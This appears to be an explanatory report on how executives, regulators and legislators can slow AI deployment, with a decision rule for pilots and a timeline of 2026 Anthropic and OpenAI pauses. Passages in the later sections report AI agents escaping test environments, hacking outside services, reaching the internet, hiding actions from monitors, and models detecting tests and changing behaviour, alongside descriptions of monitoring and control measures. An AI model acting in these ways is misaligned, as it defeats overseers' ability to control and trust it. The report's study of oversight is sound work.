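# Slowing AI Deployment: What Executives, Regulators and Public Officials Can Do, and Whether Voluntary Commitments Change Decisions

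## What it means to slow AI deployment, and who has the power to do it

Deploying an artificial intelligence (AI) system means putting it to use. A company deploys a chatbot when it opens it to the public, and a hospital deploys a product that reads X-rays when its radiologists start working with it. Slowing deployment means doing this later, on a smaller scale or under stricter conditions than one could have. The people with the power to do so are executives of companies that develop AI, managers of the firms and public agencies that buy it, regulators, and legislators.

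Most decisions of this kind are small and make no news. A few concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability available at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

Writers use "deployment" in two senses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses it to mean a developer's release of models, applications or services. In European Union law, the "deployer" is the firm or public body that uses a system under its own authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A duty on "deployers" may therefore miss a developer that only sells. A broader sense, in which anyone who puts a system to use deploys it, covers both, as well as a developer's use of its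 own model before the public sees it.

### The stages at which someone can hold a system back

The first stage is training, in which the developer fits a model to very large amounts of data (pretraining) and then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A developer that holds off on training has no new model for anyone to misuse or steal, but also none to test.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model for real work. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that this stage deserves attention because staff often use versions without the refusals and filters customers meet, which are more useful for research. The model may also read the company's private code, run programs on its servers and launch training runs. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a provider may use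 a model only in-house for its whole life.

In a limited release, the developer gives access to selected outsiders, such as security testers or a handful of customers. A general release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. How a model is released matters as well as when. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can quickly narrow or cut off access. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, loses this ability because anyone with a copy can keep running the model.

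Another organisation may then adopt the system, usually for one task or one team. The last stage, wider use within that organisation, is the easiest to reach without anyone deciding to. A law firm that buys 20 licences for a trial may have 600 a year later because each department asked for them and nobody had a reason ready for refusing.

The stages overlap. A developer can keep a model from the public for months while using it to build the next one. When AI models help to build more capable successors, which then do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of public release for this reason. Postponing a release may therefore delay the public's access without slowing the developer much. Anthropic slowed three stages in the autumn of 2026, according to The Straits Times. It postponed pretraining, pushed back the full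 internal deployment of one model and paused the general release of new ones.

### The ways of slowing

The examples in this list are invented and deliberately ordinary.

- A delay moves a start date that has not yet arrived. A bank planned to switch on a loan-assessment tool in March and moves the date to June, because nobody has checked how the tool treats applicants with short credit histories.
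- A pause stops something already under way, with the intention of resuming. A town council takes its benefits chatbot offline for two weeks while staff go through the wrong answers it gave about deadlines.
- A staged release gives a few users access first and widens it as evidence comes in. A hospital offers a note-taking assistant to one ward, and to a second only after the nurses on the first have reported.
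- A release condition is something that someone must show or do before a system goes into use, or into wider use. A head teacher will allow essay-marking software once teachers have marked 200 essays themselves and compared the results.
- A restriction of features leaves the system running with part of it switched off. An insurer lets its assistant summarise claims but not reject them.
- A withdrawal ends the use. A retailer drops a tool for sorting job applications after finding that it ranks down parents returning to work.

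In practice people blur pauses and delays. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) uses "pause" for what was mostly a delay, since pretraining had not begun. The difference matters because a pause needs a rule for restarting, while a delay has a date and needs a rule for what happens if the work is unfinished by then. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. That makes the delay conditional, and the company itself judges whether it has met the condition.

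"Withdrawal" also has a narrower legal meaning than in ordinary speech, where it covers recalls too. In the European Commission's published definitions, a withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall gets back or disables a system that deployers already have.

Release conditions are the easiest of the six to announce without slowing anything. Large developers already test their models before release, but the blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this does not make the results binding. A test slows deployment only if some result would stop the release and someone has the authority to act on that result.

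### Who holds which power

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". The main division in the table follows the same distinction, separating people who can slow a system by choice from those who can do so only where a statute gives them the power.

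| Who | Training and internal deployment | Limited and general release | Adoption and wider use elsewhere | Discretion or law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chief executive | Postpone a training run; limit which staff use a model, and for what | Choose the first users; hold features back; delay or withdraw | Cut hosted access; end a customer's contract | Discretionary, within the board's instructions, contracts and the law |
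| Developer's board | Require its approval for a run or an internal use | Require its approval for a release; replace the chief executive | Little direct reach | Company law gives the power; its use is discretionary |
| Executives of firms that adopt AI | None, beyond asking the supplier for evidence | Decline early access | Refuse, trial, attach conditions, switch off features, withdraw | Mostly discretionary; EU law sets duties for high-risk systems |
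| Heads of public agencies | None, unless the agency builds the system | Decline early access | The same choices as a firm, often with a duty to justify them publicly | Discretionary within statutes, government rules and court rulings |
| Regulators | Receive summaries of internal use, under California and New York statutes | Ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model (EU); refuse authorisation of a medical device (US) | Recall a medical device (US); withdraw a non-compliant system (EU) | Laid down in law, though the regulator usually decides when to act |
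| Legislators | Require reports, licences or limits | Require approval before release | Prohibit a use or attach duties to it | Power to make law; no day-to-day control |

A developer's chief executive is the only person in the table who can act at every stage, and can usually act fastest, but can use the same discretion to reverse a decision a week later. A board can bind its chief executive more firmly by reserving certain decisions for itself, but it has to know when one is coming.

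Executives and agency heads who buy AI have no say over what a developer trains, but they have almost complete control over its use in their own organisations. Public bodies have used this power to limit simpler tools. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six oversight arrangements, that several US jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend.

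Regulators' powers vary far more than the single row shows. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI-based medical devices before they reach patients, and can later order recalls, require new labelling or withdraw authorisation. It can also settle in advance which changes a manufacturer may make to a device without a fresh review, so that its conditions still apply after release. Rost places the UK's AI Security Institute at the other end of the range. The institute is a government body that tests frontier models with the developers' consent, and it can neither require a change nor block a release.

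The European Commission now falls between these two. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) counts the Commission's powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and ask for measures, backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Rost's statement that no institution can compel a frontier developer to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment describes the situation before that date. The Commission's power to compel may still be limited, because its *Article 93* page says it may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the restriction concerns supply to the market.

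Models that developers use only in-house are harder to regulate. Kwon and Casper find that the EU's AI Act can cover internal use when a company puts a system into service for itself. The two US state laws they examine, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, call for quarterly summaries of internal use, but neither defines "extensively", a word on which the duty partly depends. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would have let the government enforce its rules only after external release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also describes outside oversight of internal use as limited. Legal power is therefore strongest at and after general release, and before then deployment decisions rest almost entirely with a few executives.

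Legislators could change this, and several US proposals would. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "release gate", at which regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a high-risk model or require more testing. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026). A stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require government approval before deployment; in November it was still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Anthropic, itself a developer, asks in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government be able to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. None of these proposals is law. In *Priorities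 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to press for rules on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

### Capability thresholds and safety frameworks

Where the choice is theirs, developers of frontier models have mostly based release decisions on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A developer might decide that it must not release a model able to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon until the model's filters and security against theft reach a stated standard. It then tests each new model for that ability and releases those below the threshold with the usual safeguards. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add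 the stronger safeguards or hold the model back.

A safety framework is a published policy that links such thresholds to safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The page lists twelve developers with such policies, including Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework).

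These frameworks began as voluntary commitments. The company generally writes the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. Rost considers this the central weakness, but he grants that developers have put more safety measures in place than any law required and that several have delayed or restricted deployments because of their own tests. He acknowledges that his ratings are one author's judgements. The frameworks can also be vague about who has the authority to block a deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework 25% for reporting its governance structure, because the company describes a process of planning, evaluating and deciding but gives too little detail on which bodies take part.

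### Why critical thought belongs to the subject

Delaying deployment does not by itself improve a system. If the bank in the example above simply waits until June, its tool will treat applicants with short credit histories exactly as it would have in March. The three months are useful if someone runs a few hundred past applications through the tool and asks why it refuses the applicants it does. Someone must also be free to report that June is too early.

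An organisation can meet a requirement for human review without becoming any safer, because reviewers may not have time to check the system's output. A caseworker who must sign off 200 cases in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each. If she approves them all, the file will not show whether she checked any. The risk is over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong.

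In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the likelihood of reoffending. It required written warnings about the tool's limits and barred judges from treating the score as decisive. The court could not verify the tool's method, which was a trade secret, so the safeguard depends on how each judge responds to the warning.

A reviewer who is willing to check an AI system must also be able to evaluate it. Part of what she needs is what EU law calls "AI literacy", which includes the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and recognise possible harm. Rost writes, "Oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what they oversee." He thinks this assumption holds well enough for COMPAS, because the tool is a simple statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess if it were disclosed. Frontier models are harder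 to evaluate because some can detect when they are being tested, with up to 80% accuracy in the research Rost cites, and adjust their behaviour. A test that finds no dangerous ability also does not prove that the model lacks one. An evaluator who spends a six-week delay running the standard tests, and stops when the model passes them, may therefore know less about the model than she believes.

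## How to decide whether a delay is worth its cost

Delaying a system deprives its users of its benefits in the meantime, so the delay has to prevent enough harm to make up for that loss. Most published arguments about delay concern frontier models, but many also apply to a bank or council considering a three-month wait.

### The case for waiting

A fault usually does less damage if it appears while few people rely on the system or the system can do little. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, applies this to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The attack hurt nobody and cost little, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast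 comes from the head of a company with a stake in the matter. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), a column that supports slowing down, grants that cynics reasonably suspect such executives of wanting a cheaper race or a cosy cartel. But the point about scale does not depend on his motives, since a billing error in 50 accounts is cheaper to fix than the same error in 50,000.

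Some harms cannot be undone, and the column calls slowing down rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, goes further. She thinks too much regulation of AI would do far less harm than too little, because people who stop a useful technology can start it again. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects a pause to scare investors and says it "probably equals an AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. Both writers rely mostly on judgement. Their dispute matters much more for an industry-wide halt than for a single rollout, since a council that postpones a chatbot can normally launch it later.

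Safeguards also take time to build. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. Both think more time would help, but they disagree about how much each month of research would reduce the risk.

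### The case for speed

The main drawback of delay is that people go without the benefits in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligent AI might cure. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any x below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumed gain, and would fall to 33% if success added only 20 years. In a preface, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. For many settings of his fuller models, he recommends developing quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

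*Zpomalit AI je neetické, ale závodit bez pravidel také*, a column in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, argues that much of the harm from slowing AI falls on the poorest. It cites an after-school programme in Edo State, Nigeria, where pupils with an AI tutor learned in six weeks what takes others a year and a half to two years. Teachers worked with the pupils throughout, so the software alone does not explain the gains.

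Developers also learn from seeing their systems used. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, apparently published in March 2025 (Reece 2025), says that theory cannot predict every problem and that developers must test systems in the real world. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that holding back weak models can leave society fragile. If people never encounter the small version of a problem, they build no "immune system" against it, and the first failure may be large. This argument holds only where the small version comes first and does limited harm. OpenAI seems to accept some limit of this kind, since in *our principles* it expects periods when it must solve serious safety problems sufficiently before going further.

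Staff may also turn to worse tools while they wait for an approved one. Iternal's *cost of ai inaction*, a vendor's sales page, claims that 54% of employees already use AI tools their employers have not approved. A seller's figure deserves little weight, but a manager can ask her own staff what they use. If they are pasting customer records into free chatbots, one benefit of launching sooner is ending that practice.

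BCG's *The Cost of Caution with AI Investments* (2026) argues that running controlled pilots and demanding proof of returns before expanding is becoming a competitive disadvantage. The companies it considers best prepared spend 1.7% of revenue on AI, against 0.8% among laggards, and companies with deeper AI integration have higher profit margins. BCG sells advice to such companies, and profitable firms can afford to spend more on AI, so the comparison does not show that caution lowers profits.

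### A rule for a single rollout

Suppose an energy supplier wants an AI system to answer billing complaints, but the system may have a serious fault, such as promising refunds the company does not owe. The supplier can launch at once, or run a pilot first and launch only if the pilot finds no such fault. The choice between them depends on six quantities.

- p is the chance that the system has a serious fault.
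- d is the chance that the pilot finds the fault, if there is one.
- L is the loss if the fault comes to light after full rollout.
- l is the loss if it comes to light in the pilot.
- b is the monthly benefit of a sound system.
- m is the length of the delay in months.

The pilot saves L − l when the system is faulty and the pilot finds the fault, which happens with probability p·d. It costs b for each of m months when the system was sound all along, which has probability 1 − p. The supplier should therefore wait if

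p·d·(L − l) > (1 − p)·b·m

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system would save £0.2m a month, a pilot would delay rollout by three months, and a serious fault would cost £4m after full rollout but £0.4m in the pilot. The pilot has an 80% chance of finding the fault. Running it loses £0.6m of savings if the system is sound and avoids an expected £2.88m of losses if it is faulty. These balance when the probability of a serious fault is 0.6 / (0.6 + 2.88), or about 17%. If the supplier thinks a fault is more likely than that, it should run the pilot.

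The table compares the two choices over 24 months with p at 20%.

| £ million | Launch at once | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 0.8 × 24 × 0.2 = 3.84 | 0.8 × 21 × 0.2 = 3.36 |
| Expected loss | 0.2 × 4 = 0.80 | 0.2 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 4) = 0.22 |
| Net value | 3.04 | 3.14 |

The pilot is better by just under £0.1m, so spending £100,000 on staff time for it would cancel the gain. The rule leaves out this cost, which should be added to the right-hand side if it is likely to be large.

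The calculation assumes that a faulty system yields no benefit, that a sound one yields £0.2m every month from launch, and that the pilot itself earns nothing and never raises a false alarm. If a faulty system would earn money for a while before the fault appeared, the rule would understate the cost of waiting. The value of b should also include any customers lost to rivals who do not wait.

The length of the delay matters as much as the choice to delay. If p stays at 20%, each extra month costs the supplier £0.16m in expected benefit, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of finding the fault by about 22 percentage points. A one-month pilot with a 50% chance of finding the fault would be worth £0.2m more than launching at once, twice the gain from the three-month pilot. Bostrom finds a similar pattern for superintelligence. In his model, an early launch is best when safety work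 progresses either very fast or very slowly, and the longest waits are best at speeds in between.

In the example, a clean pilot cuts the chance of a fault from 20% to about 5%. That is well below 17%, so a second pilot of the same kind would not be worth its cost.

Waiting may also bring a better product. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a firm that can deploy, run a pilot or wait while AI improves. Faster progress can be a reason to put off full deployment if a system installed today would gain little from next year's improvements. In the model, a pilot is better than waiting only when what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Deploying immediately tends to be better when the system is easy to upgrade, the immediate benefit is large, or the firm learns a lot from full use. The paper does not study what companies did, and Tewari works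 at a venture capital firm.

### Where the rule fails

The rule compares two expected sums of money, so it works badly for harm that nobody can repair. If a fault could do as much damage in the pilot as after full rollout, L − l is zero and, by the rule, the launch should go ahead at once, however likely the fault is. The sensible course is to test the system where it can do no harm, or not to use it, though the rule doesn't include the option of not using it.

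When harm is irreversible, a decision-maker should ask whether people will learn about it faster than it spreads. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) applies this question to climate policy, where governments may do best to delay emission cuts if knowledge improves quickly and the climate changes slowly, but should cut early if they learn slowly and a tipping point could come fast. By analogy, a firm can launch a system and monitor it if faults show up within days and staff can reverse the results. It should hold back a system that scores children for social services, because a wrong score may go unnoticed for years.

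For frontier models, the value of delay depends on how quickly research makes them safer, which nobody has measured. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that must keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling and finish no more than 12 months late. Without further safety work, the final model in his scenario would carry about 57 times the permitted risk. With all the company's computing power devoted to safety, halving the risk takes 2.9 months, so the work needs at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were half as productive as he assumes, the developer could not meet both the ceiling and the deadline. A policy that puts safety research first and development second leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. His inputs are largely the AI Futures Project's judgements, so these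 percentages are not estimates of the real risk.

The rule also goes wrong when the person deciding counts only her own losses. Suppose the energy supplier would bear a quarter of the £4m and its customers the rest. If the supplier counts only its own share, both in the pilot and after rollout, its break-even chance is about 45% and it launches, although the full losses justify a pilot at 17%. L should include everyone's losses, even those the firm would not have to pay for. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* similarly finds that selfish actors are willing to take riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. Bostrom's case for speed counts only people alive today.

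Often nobody knows p. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects estimates of the chance that advanced AI ends in catastrophe. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said 20%, Amodei said 10–25%, and 38% of researchers in a 2023 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. These estimates concern differently worded events, and none gives the chance of a fault in a particular product. For an ordinary rollout, the supplier only has to judge whether p is above or below 17%, and a week spent testing old complaints may resolve any disagreement among its staff. The value of p can also change. Amodei rejects comparing AI risk to a roll of the dice, because the risk depends on how developers build and test their models. Time spent repairing a system lowers p, and the rule does not account for that.

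If nobody tests anything during the delay, d is zero and the supplier loses £0.48m of expected benefit for nothing. It may even be worse off, because existing risks continue. In Gan's model, pausing development stops the risk from building stronger AI systems, but the system already in use stays as dangerous as before.

### Writing down what the delay must find out

Amodei says the question about a pause was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Whoever orders a delay should answer it in writing before the delay begins, specifying which fault the organisation is looking for, how it will test for it, what result would stop the launch and who will decide. Otherwise, people under pressure to launch can easily decide afterwards that the results were good enough.

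The supplier might write that trained staff will check 320 replies against the billing rules by 30 June. If any reply promises a refund that the company does not owe, the supplier will not launch until it has fixed the system and another 320 replies have passed. This is a stopping rule, meaning a result chosen before a trial starts that will end the trial or the rollout. If all 320 pass, the supplier will launch on 1 July. If staff have checked fewer than 320 by 30 June, the head of customer service may extend the pilot once, by two weeks.

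The number of replies staff need to check depends on d, the chance that the pilot catches the fault. If the fault affects one reply in 200, staff who check 320 typical replies have about an 80% chance of seeing it. If they would notice only half the bad replies they read, they need to check about 640. For a team with time to check only 50, d is about 22% even if they notice every bad reply, and the pilot may no longer be worth running.

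Anthropic's six-week delay shows why somebody outside the team should hold the note. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights better and strengthen alignment. The aims are clear, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. The newsletter still believes Anthropic moved something, because its stock-market prospectus mentions the delay and a false statement there carries legal risk. A smaller organisation could give its auditor or board a dated copy of the note, including its estimates of p and d, before the pilot starts.

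## What the executives of AI developers can do

A developer's chief executive can slow a model's development or deployment in seven ways. Roughly in the order they come up, she can delay pretraining (as Anthropic did), put a later training run on hold, restrict what her own staff do with the model, make them wait before using it to build the next one, limit what customers can do with it, withhold its release, and move staff from building models to making them safer. Anthropic and OpenAI took all seven steps in the second half of 2026.

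Both companies kept developing AI throughout. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that each was slowing some releases but neither was stopping. Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". The table lists the main decisions by the date they took effect or became public.

| 2026 | Company | Decision | Reason given | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
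| 7 August | OpenAI | Pause internal work on GPT-6 Astra that falls short of stricter security rules | Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber ability | Job by job, as each meets the rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two-week hold on reinforcement learning for models meant for release; longer hold on the largest planned run | A July hacking incident, and Astra's cyber ability | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
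| 1 September | OpenAI | Limit Astra's most advanced cyber features to a few testers | Astra had reached the critical level | Access to widen over time |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Pause training and internal use of frontier models | A research model had reached the internet | 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to press reports | Poor results in internal safety tests | Open |
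| 30 November | Anthropic | Move pretraining of the next model from November to January | Better security and alignment | January, or later |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Wait 14 days before a new frontier model helps to build the next | Risk of recursive self-improvement | A standing rule |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Hold the general release of new frontier models | Detection of misuse not yet good enough | When detection improves |

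### Delaying pretraining

A chief executive can postpone pretraining without interrupting anyone's work, since the run has not begun. Security is a good reason to do so, because once a run starts, the company holds weights that someone could steal, and protections added halfway through leave the early versions exposed. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make theft harder, and that it set a higher safety standard for its next generation of models than it could meet at the time.

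Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, led to the delay. Nolan mentions rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company has not confirmed and some experts doubt. The delay predates those rumours, since Anthropic had already told investors in its stock-market prospectus of 26 October that it had "recently" decided to put off pretraining for more than a month, as Tech Trenches points out. The company listed the delay among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Five weeks later, Amodei publicly presented the same delay as a safety measure.

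Amodei calls six weeks a substantial loss because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which he expects to make up some of the time, according to UA.News.

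An impatient executive could easily end a delay to a training run too soon, since this takes only an order to begin. Outsiders also cannot rule out a more ordinary cause for the delay. Training runs slip when hardware arrives late or an earlier model performs worse than expected, and a company may prefer to cite safety. A dated record of the original plan, held outside the team, would help distinguish these cases.

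### Holding a reinforcement-learning run

After pretraining, a model goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Many of the tasks involve writing code and using software tools, so the model can damage real computer systems long before its release. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

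Incidents therefore tend to trigger this kind of hold. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while researchers used smaller runs to check how the models behaved. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

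OpenAI has not said how much the two-week pause cost, but it does say that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its rival Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the sort of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios, which also reported that every major AI lab had disclosed recent cyber incidents.

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. A configuration error had given a research model limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In August the company had described new controls that separated risky work from the internet. Either those controls were incomplete or they did not cover this model.

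OpenAI spent much of the second pause testing its own defences. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. Staff repaired the flaws, and training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause also did some good outside OpenAI, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool whose maintainers have since published corrected versions.

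A restart deserves more trust if it follows a serious attempt to break the new controls than if it follows only a list of them. OpenAI's restart still depended on the company's own view of what was good enough. The company said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but routes that take more effort may remain.

Outside reviewers had also found weaknesses. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

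### Restricting internal deployment

Stopping a training run does not stop staff from using existing models. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, safer way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs individually. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. Managers who stop a whole category of jobs and then restart them one by one do not have to find every dangerous job while all of them are still running.

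A test result can also trigger a restriction. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It concluded that Astra had reached that level on 1 September. If it had waited until then, staff would have used the model under the older rules for another 25 days.

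The restriction delayed work. On 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the proportion varies a good deal between jobs.

Chief executives cannot personally judge each suspicious job, so they have to give others the authority to stop one. OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. When the system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes stopping the default when the staff on duty are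 unsure.

In the autumn, Anthropic postponed what The Straits Times called the "full internal deployment" of one model. That wording would allow a smaller group of staff to use the model first, much as a company might do with a new product for customers.

### A waiting period before a new model helps build the next

When staff use a new model to help build its successor, a fault in the new model may affect the successor before anyone notices. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a rule for newly trained models that advance the frontier. Staff may not use such a model for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after its training ends. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The delay applies even if there has been no incident or bad test result.

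Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost that gathers hostile reactions to his essay. The wait is meant to keep AI's contribution to its own improvement from running out of control, and to give people time to study each model. Anthropic has some reason to worry about speed, since Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems. METR, which worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed around 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI. The estimate is hard to check because, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

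The figure allows a rough estimate of how much progress the rule delays. If going without the new model put Anthropic's researchers back to their pace of a year earlier, they would work at half speed for 14 days and lose about seven days of progress for each frontier model. The true loss is probably smaller, because they keep the previous model, which is nearly as useful. Because the loss is so small, the rule is easy for a company to adopt but does little to slow development. Its value lies mostly in what staff learn about the model in those two weeks.

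Amodei wants Congress to pass a law with a wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic's 14 days. He has said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. According to Tech Trenches, he calls the 14-day rule an experiment, and his essay describes all of Anthropic's measures as "first steps" that the company hopes to formalise. Nothing he has announced would prevent Anthropic from shortening the wait if a rival pulled ahead.

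The exemption for safety work may be harder to apply than the 14-day period. If a researcher uses the new model to make tests run faster, the change helps staff both find dangerous behaviour and train a stronger model sooner. Anthropic decides whether this counts as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei does not say whether anyone checks that the 14-day period is observed or records which jobs used the new model. Anthropic could keep such a record fairly easily, since its own computers run all the jobs.

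### Limiting access and features

A chief executive can release a model while restricting access to its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI took this approach with Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, the company announced that it would soon release Astra generally, but would at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. People who defend computer systems would get access next, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

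Other customers get a version that refuses more. When testers tried to get around the refusals, Astra turned down 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the remaining 8.5%. These include stricter limits on accounts that OpenAI considers risky and software that looks for signs of misuse.

Much of the disruption falls on legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop permitted work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before it continues. If a firm reaches the model through its own software, the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported these interruptions. A firm that runs Astra unattended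 overnight will probably find some tasks unfinished in the morning.

Executives can lift restrictions on features gradually, unlike a decision on whether to start a training run. OpenAI says it will adjust its checks to reduce needless interruptions and widen access through its security programmes. The strength of limits on who may use a model depends on how well the developer controls access. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, on the day the company announced that it was too dangerous for the public.

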